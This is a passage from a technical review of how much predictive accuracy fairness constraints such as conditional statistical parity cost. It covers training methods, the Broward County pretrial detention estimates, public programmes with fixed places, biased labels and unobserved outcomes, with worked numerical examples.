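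The objection is stronger when the output is an amount. A lender that offered every man 10,001 and every woman 10,000 would incur the largest possible penalty, because the amounts would reveal each person's sex perfectly. A lender that gave an extra million to 1% of the men would incur almost no penalty.

### Penalising the distance between distributions

Ghassemi and colleagues therefore penalise the gap itself. Their two methods, FairLeap and FairBiT, use the Wasserstein distance they propose for audits. Both train a single model on ordinary records labelled with each person's group, and the model can then make decisions without that label. Only the penalty depends on the group, so one team can calculate the penalty's effect and pass it to the developers, who never see the protected attribute. Ghassemi and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan, point out that banks often separate these teams.

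FairLeap works in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of records that includes every stratum.
2. Calculate the model's outputs for the batch.
3. In each stratum, estimate the distance between the two groups' outputs, and take a weighted average over the strata.
4. Add λ times this average to the prediction loss, adjust the model, and repeat.

The third step computes the estimate with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximation whose result changes smoothly with the model's outputs, as training requires. The weights can be any of the three kinds the team compares for audits.

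FairBiT uses Ghassemi and colleagues' second measure, which matches men's records to women's and heavily penalizes matches between strata. It first matches the factor values and then, given those, the outputs. Ghassemi and colleagues call the total penalty over all matches the bi-causal distance.

When the factor is distributed differently among men and women, some matches have to pair people from different strata, and the penalty then includes the difference in output between, say, low-income men and high-income women. This pushes the model to treat different income bands alike, which conditional statistical parity does not require.

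FairLeap has a different problem, caused by the batches. In one experiment, a batch held 128 students in ten strata, or about six of each sex per stratum. Even a perfectly fair model shows sizeable differences between groups that small, and it can reduce them by making all its outputs more alike. This may be why FairLeap sometimes lost nearly all its predictive power under strong penalties. On the cannabis survey, its AUC fell to about 0.60, the same as predicting from education alone.

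FairBiT also took about two hours to train one model on the law school data, compared with less than ten minutes for FairLeap, though part of the difference comes from FairBiT's slower code.

### Trees with parity as a hard constraint

Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, use a hard constraint. To get a rule that a person can follow, they limit the tree to three questions per record, which allows at most seven questions and eight final answers in total. Ordinary algorithms build trees one question at a time and never revisit a choice. Jo and colleagues instead search all trees of the permitted depth for the one that classifies the most training records correctly.

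They turn the search into a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem where some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables record which feature each question uses and which answer each endpoint gives. Every training record is one unit that flows from the top of the tree to an exit marked "yes" or "no", and the program maximises the number of records that reach the correct exit. To limit the gap for conditional statistical parity, it adds

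|approval rate of group a in ℓ − approval rate of group b in ℓ| ≤ δ

for every stratum and every pair of groups. The number of people in each group and stratum is fixed, so each rate is a sum of flows divided by a constant. The constraint is therefore linear after splitting the absolute value into two inequalities, and standard software can handle it.

A solution always exists, because a tree that refuses everyone has no gaps, but finding the best tree can take a long time. Jo and colleagues stopped each run after three hours on four processors. On the COMPAS data, trees with two levels of questions took 50 minutes on average. Runs for trees with three levels almost always hit the limit, so nobody knows whether those trees were the best possible. For the Adult records, they trained on only 2,700 people to save computing time.

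### What the experiments found

Three of these teams tested their methods on conditional statistical parity itself.

| Team | Data | Protected attribute | Legitimate factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Adult, 45,222 people | Sex | Occupation (14 values) |
| | Dutch census, 38,655 people | Sex | Education (7 values) |
| | COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | Charge degree (2 values) |
| Ghassemi and colleagues | Adult, sample of 5,000 people | Sex | Occupation |
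| | Cannabis survey, 1,885 people | Sex | Education (9 values) |
| | Law school, 21,027 students | Sex | Admission test score (10 bands) |
| | Crime rates, 1,994 US communities | Share of black residents | Median income (10 bands) |
| Jo and colleagues | COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race (4 groups) | Number of prior crimes |

Xu and colleagues had no existing method for conditional parity to compare with DCFR, so they adapted LAFTR, an adversarial method for equalized odds, by replacing the outcome with the legitimate factor. On COMPAS, DCFR was more accurate than this baseline at the same gap. On the other two datasets the methods were about equally accurate, but DCFR reached smaller gaps, especially on the Adult records, which have the most strata. The adapted baseline gives every combination of group and stratum the same total weight, so a few people in a rare combination can dominate training.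 Its adversary also does not receive the legitimate factor as input. Xu and colleagues published trade-off curves but no table of figures, so it is hard to state how much the fairness constraint reduces accuracy.

Ghassemi and colleagues knew of only one earlier method, DCFR, for legitimate factors with many values. They compared their methods with DCFR, a Wasserstein penalty for statistical parity, two forms of adversarial training, and a technique that alters the features before training. They ran each setting ten times. For each method, the table shows the setting that left the smallest gap while keeping the AUC on the cannabis survey at 0.80 or above and the mean squared error on law school grades at 0.78 or below. The model in the last row uses only the legitimate factor and misses both limits.

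| Method | Cannabis survey: AUC | Gap left | Law school: error | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.85 | 100% | 0.76 | 100% |
| FairBiT | 0.81 | 6% | 0.77 | 23% |
| FairLeap, equal weights | 0.82 | 26% | 0.78 | 10% |
| DCFR | 0.80 | 38% | 0.73 | 33% |
| Penalty for statistical parity | 0.81 | 34% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Legitimate factor only | 0.60 | 0% | 0.81 | 0% |

The gap is the distance between the groups' outputs within each stratum, averaged over strata, with each stratum weighted by its mean share of the two groups. FairBiT removed 94% of the gap on the survey and lowered AUC by 0.04. On the law school data, DCFR had a lower error than the unconstrained model. The constraint probably did not cause this, because DCFR's error was lower even with the constraint at its weakest setting, and its network uses the student's sex differently.

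In the law school results, strengthening FairBiT's penalty also worsened conditional statistical parity. Increasing λ from 0.77 to 10 raised the error from 0.77 to 0.80 and the average gap within strata from 23% to 36% of its original size, even though the bi-causal distance kept falling. Men and women had different test scores, so the stronger penalty probably acted by making predictions similar across score bands.

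The Adult results are less reliable. At one setting, the technique that alters features changes nothing, so a model trained at that setting should perform like the unconstrained one. However, its AUC was 0.88, while the unconstrained model's was 0.83. Some of the differences between methods on this dataset therefore reflect how well each network happened to train.

Neither team compared its method with separate thresholds for each group and stratum. This matters most for DCFR, because a lender that can use the protected attribute in its decisions could set those thresholds instead.

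For decision trees, the evidence on conditional statistical parity comes only from the COMPAS data. Jo and colleagues chart their results without a competing method because none of the five they used for comparison could handle the criterion. One of the five was the grid search of Agarwal and colleagues. Its constraints can express the criterion, so the limitation is in the version that Jo and colleagues ran. On COMPAS with other criteria, the grid search gave erratic results, which Jo and colleagues attribute to the number of racial groups.

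Across the criteria they tested on COMPAS, their trees were between 55% and 68% accurate, with gaps from 0 to 25 points. The least accurate trees did about as well as predicting that nobody will reoffend, which satisfies every one of these criteria and is right about 55% of the time, since about 45% of the defendants in this dataset reoffended. At the same gap, the best complex models were 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the trees on average, but they rarely came close to full parity. That average doesn't include conditional statistical parity, so the accuracy lost by using a short tree under this criterion is still unmeasured.

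## Accuracy costs measured on real data

Corbett-Davies and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of the loss from imposing conditional statistical parity in practice. They calculated what a court would lose by applying three fairness criteria when deciding whom to detain before trial.

### Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records from Broward County, Florida, where the news organisation ProPublica had investigated the COMPAS risk tool. They kept black and white defendants who received a COMPAS score within 30 days of their arrest, and left out arrests for ordinary traffic crimes. Because they needed to know how each case turned out, they kept only people who were arrested for a violent crime within two years or who spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest. That left 3,377 defendants.

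The team predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS scores run only from 1 to 10, and nobody had fitted them to Broward County, so the team trained its own risk score, a logistic regression on every available feature except race. On defendants held out of training, its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the model's AUC.

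Every rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. The number of prior convictions, in the four bins described earlier, was the only legitimate factor. For each criterion, the team chose the thresholds that prevented as much violent crime as possible. The results are averages over 100 random splits, each with 30% of the defendants held back for testing.

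Without a fairness constraint, the best rule applies one threshold to everybody. It detained 40% of black and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent re-arrest, it detained 32% of black and 14% of white defendants. The table shows the results when the rule had to meet each criterion.

| Criterion | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
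| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

A defendant is "low risk" if the single threshold would have released them. The increase is relative to the violent crime that released defendants would commit under the single threshold, which is only part of the county's violent crime.

Because the number of detainees is fixed, a court can detain a low-risk person only by releasing a higher-risk one. Many of these swaps leave the number of errors unchanged, because either both people or neither would have been re-arrested for a violent crime. But when the released person commits a violent crime and the detained one would not have, the court loses one true positive and makes two more errors, a false negative and a false positive.

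Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not report error rates, but their figures imply an upper limit. Detention rates of 40% for black defendants, 18% for white defendants and 30% overall imply that about 55% of the defendants were black. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives violent re-arrest rates in Broward County of 21% for black defendants and 12% for white ones, or about 17% overall. The single threshold detains the riskiest defendants, so the rate among those it releases is below 17%. At most about 400 of the 3,377 defendants would therefore be released and later arrested for violence.

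A 4% increase under conditional statistical parity is then at most 16 more people, and so at most 32 more errors, which raises the error rate by at most 0.9 percentage points. Under statistical parity, the increase is at most 36 people, which raises the error rate by at most 2.1 points.

Conditional statistical parity loses less accuracy than statistical parity partly because it needs fewer swaps, about 100 among 1,013 detainees compared with about 170. Each swap also adds roughly a quarter less violent crime on average. Black defendants in Broward County had higher risk scores in part because they were more likely to have prior arrests, a strong predictor of reoffending. A court that conditions on prior convictions may keep the gap in detention rates that they explain and has to close only the gap within each prior-conviction bin.

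The error rate is a poor measure for this decision. The court detains 30% of defendants when only about 17% are re-arrested for a violent crime, so at least 13% of all defendants are false positives under any of these rules. A court that only wanted to minimize errors would detain hardly anyone. Counting crimes at a fixed number of detentions avoids that problem.

### What the Broward figures leave open

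Corbett-Davies and colleagues say the 4% figure depends significantly on the choice of legitimate factor. It would be zero if every feature counted as legitimate and 9% if none did, and some factors could raise it above 9%.

The bins also matter, because a defendant with five convictions falls into the same top bin as one with fifteen. If black defendants in that bin have longer records, the court has to close a gap that the number of convictions would explain.

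The sample is also small for estimating changes of a few percent. Each test set held about 1,013 people, of whom at most 120 would be released and re-arrested for a violent crime. A 4% increase is about five more people, and a 9% increase is about eleven. Averaging over 100 splits reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every split reuses the same 3,377 people, and the published table gives no margin of error.

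These results all come from one county in one period, and costs would be lower in a place where black and white defendants had more similar risk scores. The results also rely on arrests as a measure of crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that this makes the estimated cost of fairness too high.

### One criterion or several

Few other studies have measured how much accuracy is lost by enforcing conditional statistical parity. Papers that introduce training methods for it mostly report other measures or present charts. The remaining evidence is mainly about statistical parity and equalized odds. It shows what increases or reduces the accuracy loss, but it doesn't give a figure for conditional statistical parity.

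Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, compared imposing one fairness criterion with imposing several on the same data. They used COMPAS and ACSIncome, which comes from a large US census survey and was created to replace the older Adult income records, and averaged over 50 random runs. They required each gap between groups to be at most five points. The criteria were statistical parity, equalized odds, and predictive parity, which requires that among people with a positive decision, the same share of each group has the outcome. They count equalized odds as two constraints, one for each error rate, so their full set has four.

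| Requirement | COMPAS: accuracy | Gap in positive decisions | Gap in predictive parity | ACSIncome: accuracy | Gap in positive decisions | Gap in predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 28 points | 7 points | 79% | 25 points | 23 points |
| Statistical parity | 67% | 6 | 15 | 78% | 6 | 35 |
| Equalized odds | 67% | 10 | 14 | 78% | 12 | 33 |
| All four constraints | 61% | 5 | 7 | 69% | 5 | 7 |

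Statistical parity alone closed more than three-quarters of the gap and lowered accuracy by about one point on both datasets. Exact parity would have lowered accuracy more than this five-point tolerance. For equalized odds on the Adult records, *CAFP* (2026) reports somewhat larger losses, between 2.5% and 2.8% for three types of model.

Imposing all four constraints together lowered accuracy by seven points on COMPAS and ten on ACSIncome. The table shows that statistical parity conflicts with predictive parity. On COMPAS, imposing statistical parity widened the gap in predictive parity from 7 to 15 points. The lender in the worked example faced the same conflict when its extra borrowers from one group defaulted more often.

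Simple algebra shows why satisfying all the constraints at once lowers accuracy so much. Suppose both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate r, and the same share v of those decisions is correct. True positives then make up r × v of each group, and a group with base rate b has a true positive rate of r × v / b. With invented base rates of 50% and 40% and v = 0.7, the two true positive rates differ by 0.35 × r. To keep that difference within five percentage points, r can't exceed about 14%, so the classifier misses most of the people who have the outcome. If the groups are equally large, its accuracy is about 61%, which is close to what Jiang and Dobriban measured on COMPAS.

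Their method did not cause the loss. It works out which combinations of true and false positive rates each group's scores can achieve, picks the most accurate combination that meets the constraints, and reaches it with thresholds and some random changes to decisions. They also calculated the best that any adjustment of the same scores could do with access to the test outcomes, which was 62% on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome.

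Accuracy fell further in another experiment on ACSIncome, where Jiang and Dobriban required equal true positive rates, predictive parity, and equal shares of people with the outcome among those who got a negative decision. Even with a tolerance of ten points, accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the best possible adjustment did no better. The constraints also doubled the gap in positive decision rates, from 24 points to 48, which moved the classifier much further from statistical parity than it was without them.

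The same arithmetic applies to conditional statistical parity within every stratum where base rates differ. A lender that has to meet only this constraint may lose little accuracy, but the loss is likely to be much larger if a regulator also requires predictive parity within income bands.

### A benchmark where the cost looks enormous

The largest losses for statistical parity alone come from *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), which applied Fairlearn's threshold tool in eight evaluations. Two of the eight use the same law school records, and accuracy costs are available for only five.

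| Data | What the model predicts | Accuracy lost under statistical parity |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 3.5 points or less |
| Folktables (US census survey) | Income | 3.5 points or less |
| Students in a mathematics course | School performance | 7.6 points for two of three models |
| MEPS (US health survey) | Use of medical care | 7.1 to 13.3 points |
| Law school students | Passing the bar exam | 1.0, 14.8 and 15.9 points |

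Narla points out that these figures combine the effect of the fairness constraint with the effect of changing how thresholds were chosen. The original models used the ordinary threshold of 0.5. The fair versions used thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of correct decisions among people with the outcome and among people without it. The study has no unconstrained model whose thresholds were chosen the same way, so the two effects can't be separated.

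Switching the objective from accuracy to balanced accuracy can greatly reduce accuracy when one outcome is much more common. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) describes a version of the law school records in which 89.1% of the students have the positive outcome, or 891 passes and 109 failures per 1,000 students. For a student with probability p of passing, predicting "pass" instead of "fail" raises the expected accuracy among students who pass by p/891 and lowers it among students who fail by (1 − p)/109. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two accuracies, so predicting "pass" increases it only if p is above 0.891. A classifier that maximises balanced accuracy therefore predicts failure for a student with an 80% chance of passing, which raises the chance of an error from 0.2 to 0.8. If a quarter of the students had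 scores around 0.8, this would lower accuracy by 15 points even with no fairness constraint.

A model that predicts that everybody will pass satisfies statistical parity exactly, and conditional statistical parity too, whatever the legitimate factors. It would be right about 89% of the time. The best unconstrained model in Narla's test was right 91.3% of the time. So if the base rate is the same in both versions of the data, exact parity need not reduce accuracy by more than about two points there. The random forest's result is consistent with this, since it lost 1.0 point while its gap shrank from 34 points to 1.

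The lending data show the same shift in objective. About 20% of the borrowers in the Lending Club records defaulted. One unconstrained model flagged fewer than 4% of borrowers in each income quartile as likely to default. The fair version of that model flagged about 40% in every quartile, so it reached parity by turning down far more people, including the poorest.

On COMPAS, where about 45% of defendants reoffended, balanced accuracy and plain accuracy are highest at nearly the same threshold, and the tool reduced accuracy only slightly. But it also left much of the gap between groups in place. The test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and these eight people determined the headline gaps. Among groups of at least 30 people, the gap between the most and least flagged groups went from 20 to 39 points, depending on the model, to between 16 and 20. On Folktables, it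 fell from about 30 points to between 8 and 18. On both datasets, accuracy fell by 3.5 points or less, and parity was only partial.

Enforcing parity can also widen a small gap. In two models of farm loans, the gaps between types of business grew from 0.5 and 0.9 points to 1.6 and 3.1 points after the constraint. Thresholds set on a sample have some error on new data, and that error can be larger than a tiny original gap.

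### Programmes with a fixed number of places

Many public agencies use risk scores to decide whom to help, with room for only so many people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four cases of this kind:

- Johnson County, Kansas, planned mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
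- San Jose, California, had 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties to inspect and could not visit them all in a year.
- El Salvador's Ministry of Education wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out, among about 300,000 in the state of San Salvador.
- A hypothetical programme would help 1,000 projects on DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, that might miss their funding goal.

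They aimed for equal recall, also called equal opportunity, which means that a programme should reach the same share of the people in need in each group. Without adjustment, the models chosen in Kansas over the years had recall 40% to 100% higher for white people than for black people, and the disparity between groups of students in El Salvador reached 250%.

Their correction is easy to carry out. The agency ranks each group's members by risk score and notes, at each position, the share of the group's people in need who rank at or above it. It then merges the rankings in order of that share and takes people from the top until the places run out. Rodolfa and colleagues set the number of places per group using one period's data and tested the result on the next, so the test resembles actual use.

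Precision, the share of selected people who had the need, changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant. One point of precision is five people out of 500 in Kansas and would be 100 students in San Salvador. Because the number of places is fixed, losing those 100 true positives would also add 100 false positives. The result would be 200 more errors among 300,000 students, or less than 0.1 points of accuracy.

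Much of the apparent contrast with the Broward results comes from the choice of denominator. Measured as precision among detainees, the loss in Broward County is at most 1.6 points under conditional statistical parity and 3.6 under statistical parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expressed the same loss as a percentage of the crimes committed by released defendants. Both measures are valid, but precision is more relevant to an agency that has 500 places and cares how many it wastes, while the percentage is more relevant to a court concerned about extra crimes.

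Some real difference remains because equal recall allows a programme to select more people from a group in which more people need help. Statistical parity forbids that, so it requires more swaps wherever base rates differ. Conditional statistical parity forbids it only within a stratum.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two further reasons why they lost little accuracy. When places are few, the threshold falls high in the ranking, where many people on both sides of it are in need, so a small shift is enough to equalise recall. Their models may also have predicted about equally well for each group. They expect larger losses where places are less scarce or where the features are much less predictive for one group. They did not test either explanation fully. When they varied the number of places in Kansas, precision was essentially the same with and without the correction at every size they tried,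 which gives the first explanation little support.

### Better data instead of a constraint

Accuracy and fairness sometimes improve together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studies property taxes in the United States, where local officials estimate each home's value and tax the owner in proportion. The tax is unfair if owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's true value than owners of expensive ones.

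Poor information produces that pattern. Suppose two homes are worth 100,000 and 500,000, and an assessor who knows little about them guesses 200,000 and 400,000. A tax of 1% of assessed value then takes 2% of the cheaper home's real value and 0.8% of the more expensive one's. An assessor with better records might guess 120,000 and 480,000. These more accurate estimates make the tax fairer, with rates of 1.2% and 0.96%.

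Smith and colleagues tested for a trade-off between accuracy and fairness using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95% of US counties. They first compared simulated models that used three characteristics of each property with models that used up to twelve more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then added public neighbourhood census data to counties' existing assessments. This produced significant changes in only 238 of 1,619 counties. Both measures improved in 229 of them, and the other nine showed a trade-off.

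Accuracy and fairness can still conflict in property tax assessment. Owners of expensive homes appeal their assessments far more often than owners of cheap homes. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth of homes by price appeal four times as often as those in the bottom fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, so they make assessments more accurate on average, but they also lower richer owners' taxes and leave the errors on cheap homes in place.

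These results don't show that parity constraints have no accuracy cost, because the models received more information and were under no constraint. Most counties' current assessments could improve a lot with more information, and Smith and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to agencies that already do nearly as well as possible. The notion of fairness is also different, because a perfect valuation gives a perfectly proportional tax, whereas a perfect prediction of who will repay violates statistical parity whenever base rates differ.

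*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports tests on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and bank marketing data in which better accuracy lowered total unfairness across several metrics, while existing fairness methods mostly moved it from one metric to another. Adding a feature lowers the error rate, but if the feature separates the groups within a stratum, it also widens the gap that the lender has to close to meet conditional statistical parity.

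### Why the cost differs so much

The accuracy cost grows with the number of decisions that change and with how clear-cut each one was. The Broward court had to swap about one detainee in six to reach statistical parity, but the people swapped were close enough in risk that each swap added at most 0.2 violent crimes on average. If the risk scores had separated defendants more sharply, the same number of swaps would have added more violent crime. A better model can therefore increase the accuracy cost of parity even as it lowers the error rate.

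Conditioning most directly affects how many decisions must change. Conditioning on a factor that explains much of the gap, as prior convictions did in Broward County, leaves fewer to change. Conditioning on a factor unrelated to the gap loses about as much accuracy as statistical parity, because each stratum resembles the whole population. Before enforcing a constraint, an organisation can compare groups' approval rates within each stratum and examine the scores of people just above and below the threshold. These checks need no outcome data beyond what was used to train the model.

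Accuracy can hide the harm done by a parity constraint when one outcome is much more common than the other. Releasing every defendant in Broward County would satisfy all three criteria and be correct for about 83% of them, since only about 17% are re-arrested for a violent offence. It might well be more accurate than the rule that detains 30%, but it would make the risk score useless. The law school classifier that predicts that everyone will pass has the same defect. When one outcome is rare, a small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a constraint does little harm, unless the number of positive decisions is fixed, as it was in Broward County and in the four public programmes.

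## When lost accuracy misstates the cost

An accuracy cost counts how many more decisions disagree with recorded outcomes once a fairness constraint applies. This count can overstate or understate the harm when the records are biased or incomplete, or when some errors do far more damage than others.

### Errors in the labels

Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. In the admissions example where both programmes favour men, local massaging corrects 100 of 2,000 labels. A classifier that reproduces the corrected labels exactly is only 95% accurate against the original labels, while one that copies the biased committee is 100% accurate. The five-point loss of accuracy equals the share of labels that were corrected. If the correction is right, the constrained classifier makes no errors and the other makes 100.

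A constraint can also lead a learning algorithm to make better decisions from biased labels. Suppose a firm trains a classifier on managers' assessments of 1,000 candidates, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group have strong records. Nine in ten candidates with strong records suit the job, as do one in ten of the others. The managers assessed group A correctly but marked half of the suitable candidates in B as unsuitable. Only 45% of the candidates in B with strong records have a positive label, so the classifier that best fits the labels rejects everyone in B. The best-fitting classifier that satisfies statistical parity accepts the candidates with strong records in both groups.

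| | Errors against the managers' labels | Errors against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 130 (13%) | 180 (18%) |
| Statistical parity | 140 (14%) | 100 (10%) |

The firm would measure an accuracy cost of one percentage point, although parity has lowered the true error rate by eight.

Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this with simulations in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), because real datasets rarely include the true labels. They generated some of the data. For the rest, they used the COMPAS records, treated recorded reoffending as the truth, and added bias to the labels. They trained several classifiers on the biased labels and scored each one against both the biased and the true labels. The classifiers closer to statistical parity sometimes looked less accurate on the biased labels, but they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier on the true labels, and their advantage grew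 with the amount of bias.

This result depends on the groups having equal true rates, which Wick and colleagues built into the simulated data and created in COMPAS by dropping some records. When they kept the difference between the groups in COMPAS, parity at first reduced accuracy, even against the true labels, and improved it only once the added bias was large.

### Which bias a constraint can undo

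Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out mathematically when a constraint recovers the best classifier. In their model, the best classifier accepts the same share of each group, has the same error rate in each, and makes its errors at random. The training data for group A are unbiased, but the data for group B have one or both of two biases. Labelling bias turns some positive labels into negative ones, as the managers did. Under-representation bias removes some people with positive labels from the data.

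They prove that equal opportunity (equal acceptance rates among people with positive labels) can undo both faults. Both faults affect positive cases in B at random, so they don't change the share of the remaining positive cases that the best rule accepts. In the hiring example, that rule accepts 90% of candidates with positive labels in each group, even after the managers' mistakes.

The constraint must also stop the algorithm from choosing a worse rule that fits the biased data better, such as rejecting everyone. Under the constraint, rejecting everyone in group B means rejecting everyone in group A too, which fits the data worse than the best rule does if A is large enough and the outcome is predictable enough. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people, equal opportunity recovers the best rule however strong the bias is. Outside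 the theorem's conditions, the algorithm may accept everyone or no one.

Equalized odds fails under labelling bias. When the best rule selects suitable candidates whom the managers labelled unsuitable, they count as false positives, so the rule appears to have a false positive rate of 37% in group B and 10% in group A.

Statistical parity overcorrects when one group's positive cases are missing from the data. Suppose group B has 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable candidates, and half of the suitable ones never enter the data. A perfect classifier would accept 50 of the 150 who remain, or a third, compared with half of group A. If A is much larger, parity pushes the classifier to accept 75 people in B, including 25 who are unsuitable. Applied to all 200 candidates in B, that classifier would accept about 62%. Wick and colleagues saw the same overcorrection when they removed some of the protected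 group's positive cases. They avoided it by measuring the parity gap on a large set of unlabelled records from which no cases had been removed.

Blum and Stangl's model implies that statistical parity can work when labelling bias is the only fault, although they state that it fails in this case too. Changing labels does not change anyone's features, so the best rule still accepts equal shares of both groups. Among the rules that do so, it fits the biased labels best under the same conditions as for equal opportunity. This agrees with the simulations of Wick and colleagues and with the hiring example.

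The same reasoning applies to conditional statistical parity within each stratum, and the assumption it needs is often more plausible, because the groups need equal shares of strong candidates only among people with the same legitimate factors. But if past discrimination has shaped those factors, conditioning on them preserves the effects of that discrimination.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result for equal opportunity to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier of the chosen type is itself fair and robust. Existing methods may fall short of the theory. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports tests on face photographs with two levels of label bias. At the higher level, an ordinary model had a 25-point gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. Two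 established fairness methods, FairBatch and FERM, left gaps of 25 and 22.5 points, so they barely imposed the parity that was supposed to repair the decisions. Their accuracy was 72% and 78% respectively, compared with 77% for the ordinary model.

A company cannot tell from its labels alone whether they are biased, so it needs other evidence. The enlarged 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example from American policing. Members of racial minorities who commit drug offences are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who do. For violent crime, the racial mix of people arrested matches victims' reports and people's accounts of their own offending. A cost estimate based on violent re-arrest, like the one for Broward County, is therefore less exposed to label bias than one based on re-arrest for any offence.

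### Outcomes that nobody observed

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether people reoffend only if it releases them. These outcomes are missing for many of the people who would get a different decision under a parity constraint.

Suppose a bank approved 600 of 1,000 past applicants. A new rule meets conditional statistical parity by approving the same 600 plus 50 of the 400 the bank refused. If the bank tests the rule only on the 600, it will find no loss of accuracy. If it counts everyone it refused as a defaulter, it will find 50 more errors, a loss of five percentage points. Neither figure depends on whether the 50 would have repaid. If 30 of them would have, the old rule was wrong about 30 and the new one is wrong about 20, so accuracy rises by one point. If only ten would have, accuracy falls by three points.

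Using approved applicants to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid can also mislead. Loan officers may have approved some people with weak records because of something the data leave out, such as a good reference. Those people may repay more often than refused applicants with the same records would, so the estimate would overstate repayment and understate the cost of approving more people.

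The problem can also get worse over time. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a review for the European Commission, describes a court that releases women more often than men. The court therefore collects more data on how women behave after release, and can train a classifier that predicts their behaviour better than men's. If the court then has to release equal shares of both sexes, it will choose less accurately which men to release, and the released men's record will look worse than it needed to.

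Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers can fill in some of the missing outcomes. If a bank assigns applications to its officers at random, the loans approved by the most lenient officers show whether some of the applicants whom stricter officers would have refused repay. A bank can also get an unbiased estimate by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it has to bear the losses when they default.

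### Different rates under one threshold

Lost accuracy can also greatly understate the cost of a fairness constraint. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows this for diabetes screening with survey data on about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. A blood test is worthwhile if the chance of having diabetes times the benefit of early treatment exceeds the cost of the test, and medical researchers suggest testing everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Applying that threshold to both groups selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans.

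To satisfy statistical parity, a health service could raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients, which would test 75% of each group. This would benefit nobody, because some Asian patients would miss a test they should have and some white patients would have one that isn't worth the trouble.

The error rate barely reflects this harm. Suppose that, among 1,000 people from each group, 60 Asian patients with an average risk of 1.8% lose the test and 60 white patients with an average risk of 1.25% gain it. A threshold of 1.5% implies that treating one case early is worth the cost of about 67 tests. The Asian patients' loss then equals the cost of 12 tests, and the white patients' loss equals the cost of 10. Yet the number of wrong decisions rises by less than one among the 2,000 people, because the false positives that parity adds in one group almost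 cancel those it removes in the other.

The 12-point gap arises because the two groups' risks are distributed differently, not because the threshold is unfair to anyone. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns the margin, the risk at which a decision-maker switches from no to yes. Approval rates and false positive rates also depend on how many people lie far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even when the margin is the same for everyone.

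*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* proves that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no rule that maximises utility satisfies statistical parity exactly. A random draw has zero probability of producing an exception. The theorem does not give the size of the utility loss from imposing parity, which can be small.

Conditioning on legitimate factors does not necessarily help. Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index. If a health service treats age and body mass index as the legitimate factors and uses no other features except race, conditional statistical parity requires it to test both groups at the same rate in every stratum, so the best it can do is ignore race. In the same analysis, a race-blind threshold of 1.5% amounts to a threshold of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. The 3% is further from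 the right threshold than the 2.2% under statistical parity.

### When the protected group loses

Parity can take benefits away from the group it is meant to protect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* examines a programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs, using synthetic data modelled on the records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 black patients. The programme has room for about 1,000 people and selects those most likely to have high medical costs.

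| Rule | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates or statistical parity | 747 | 113 |

Black patients are more likely to have high costs, so equalising enrolment rates means raising the threshold for them. The constraint adds 22 errors among nearly 50,000 patients, which raises the error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points, but it removes almost half of the black patients from the programme. Among women aged 25 to 34, black patients have lower costs, so parity enrols more of them.

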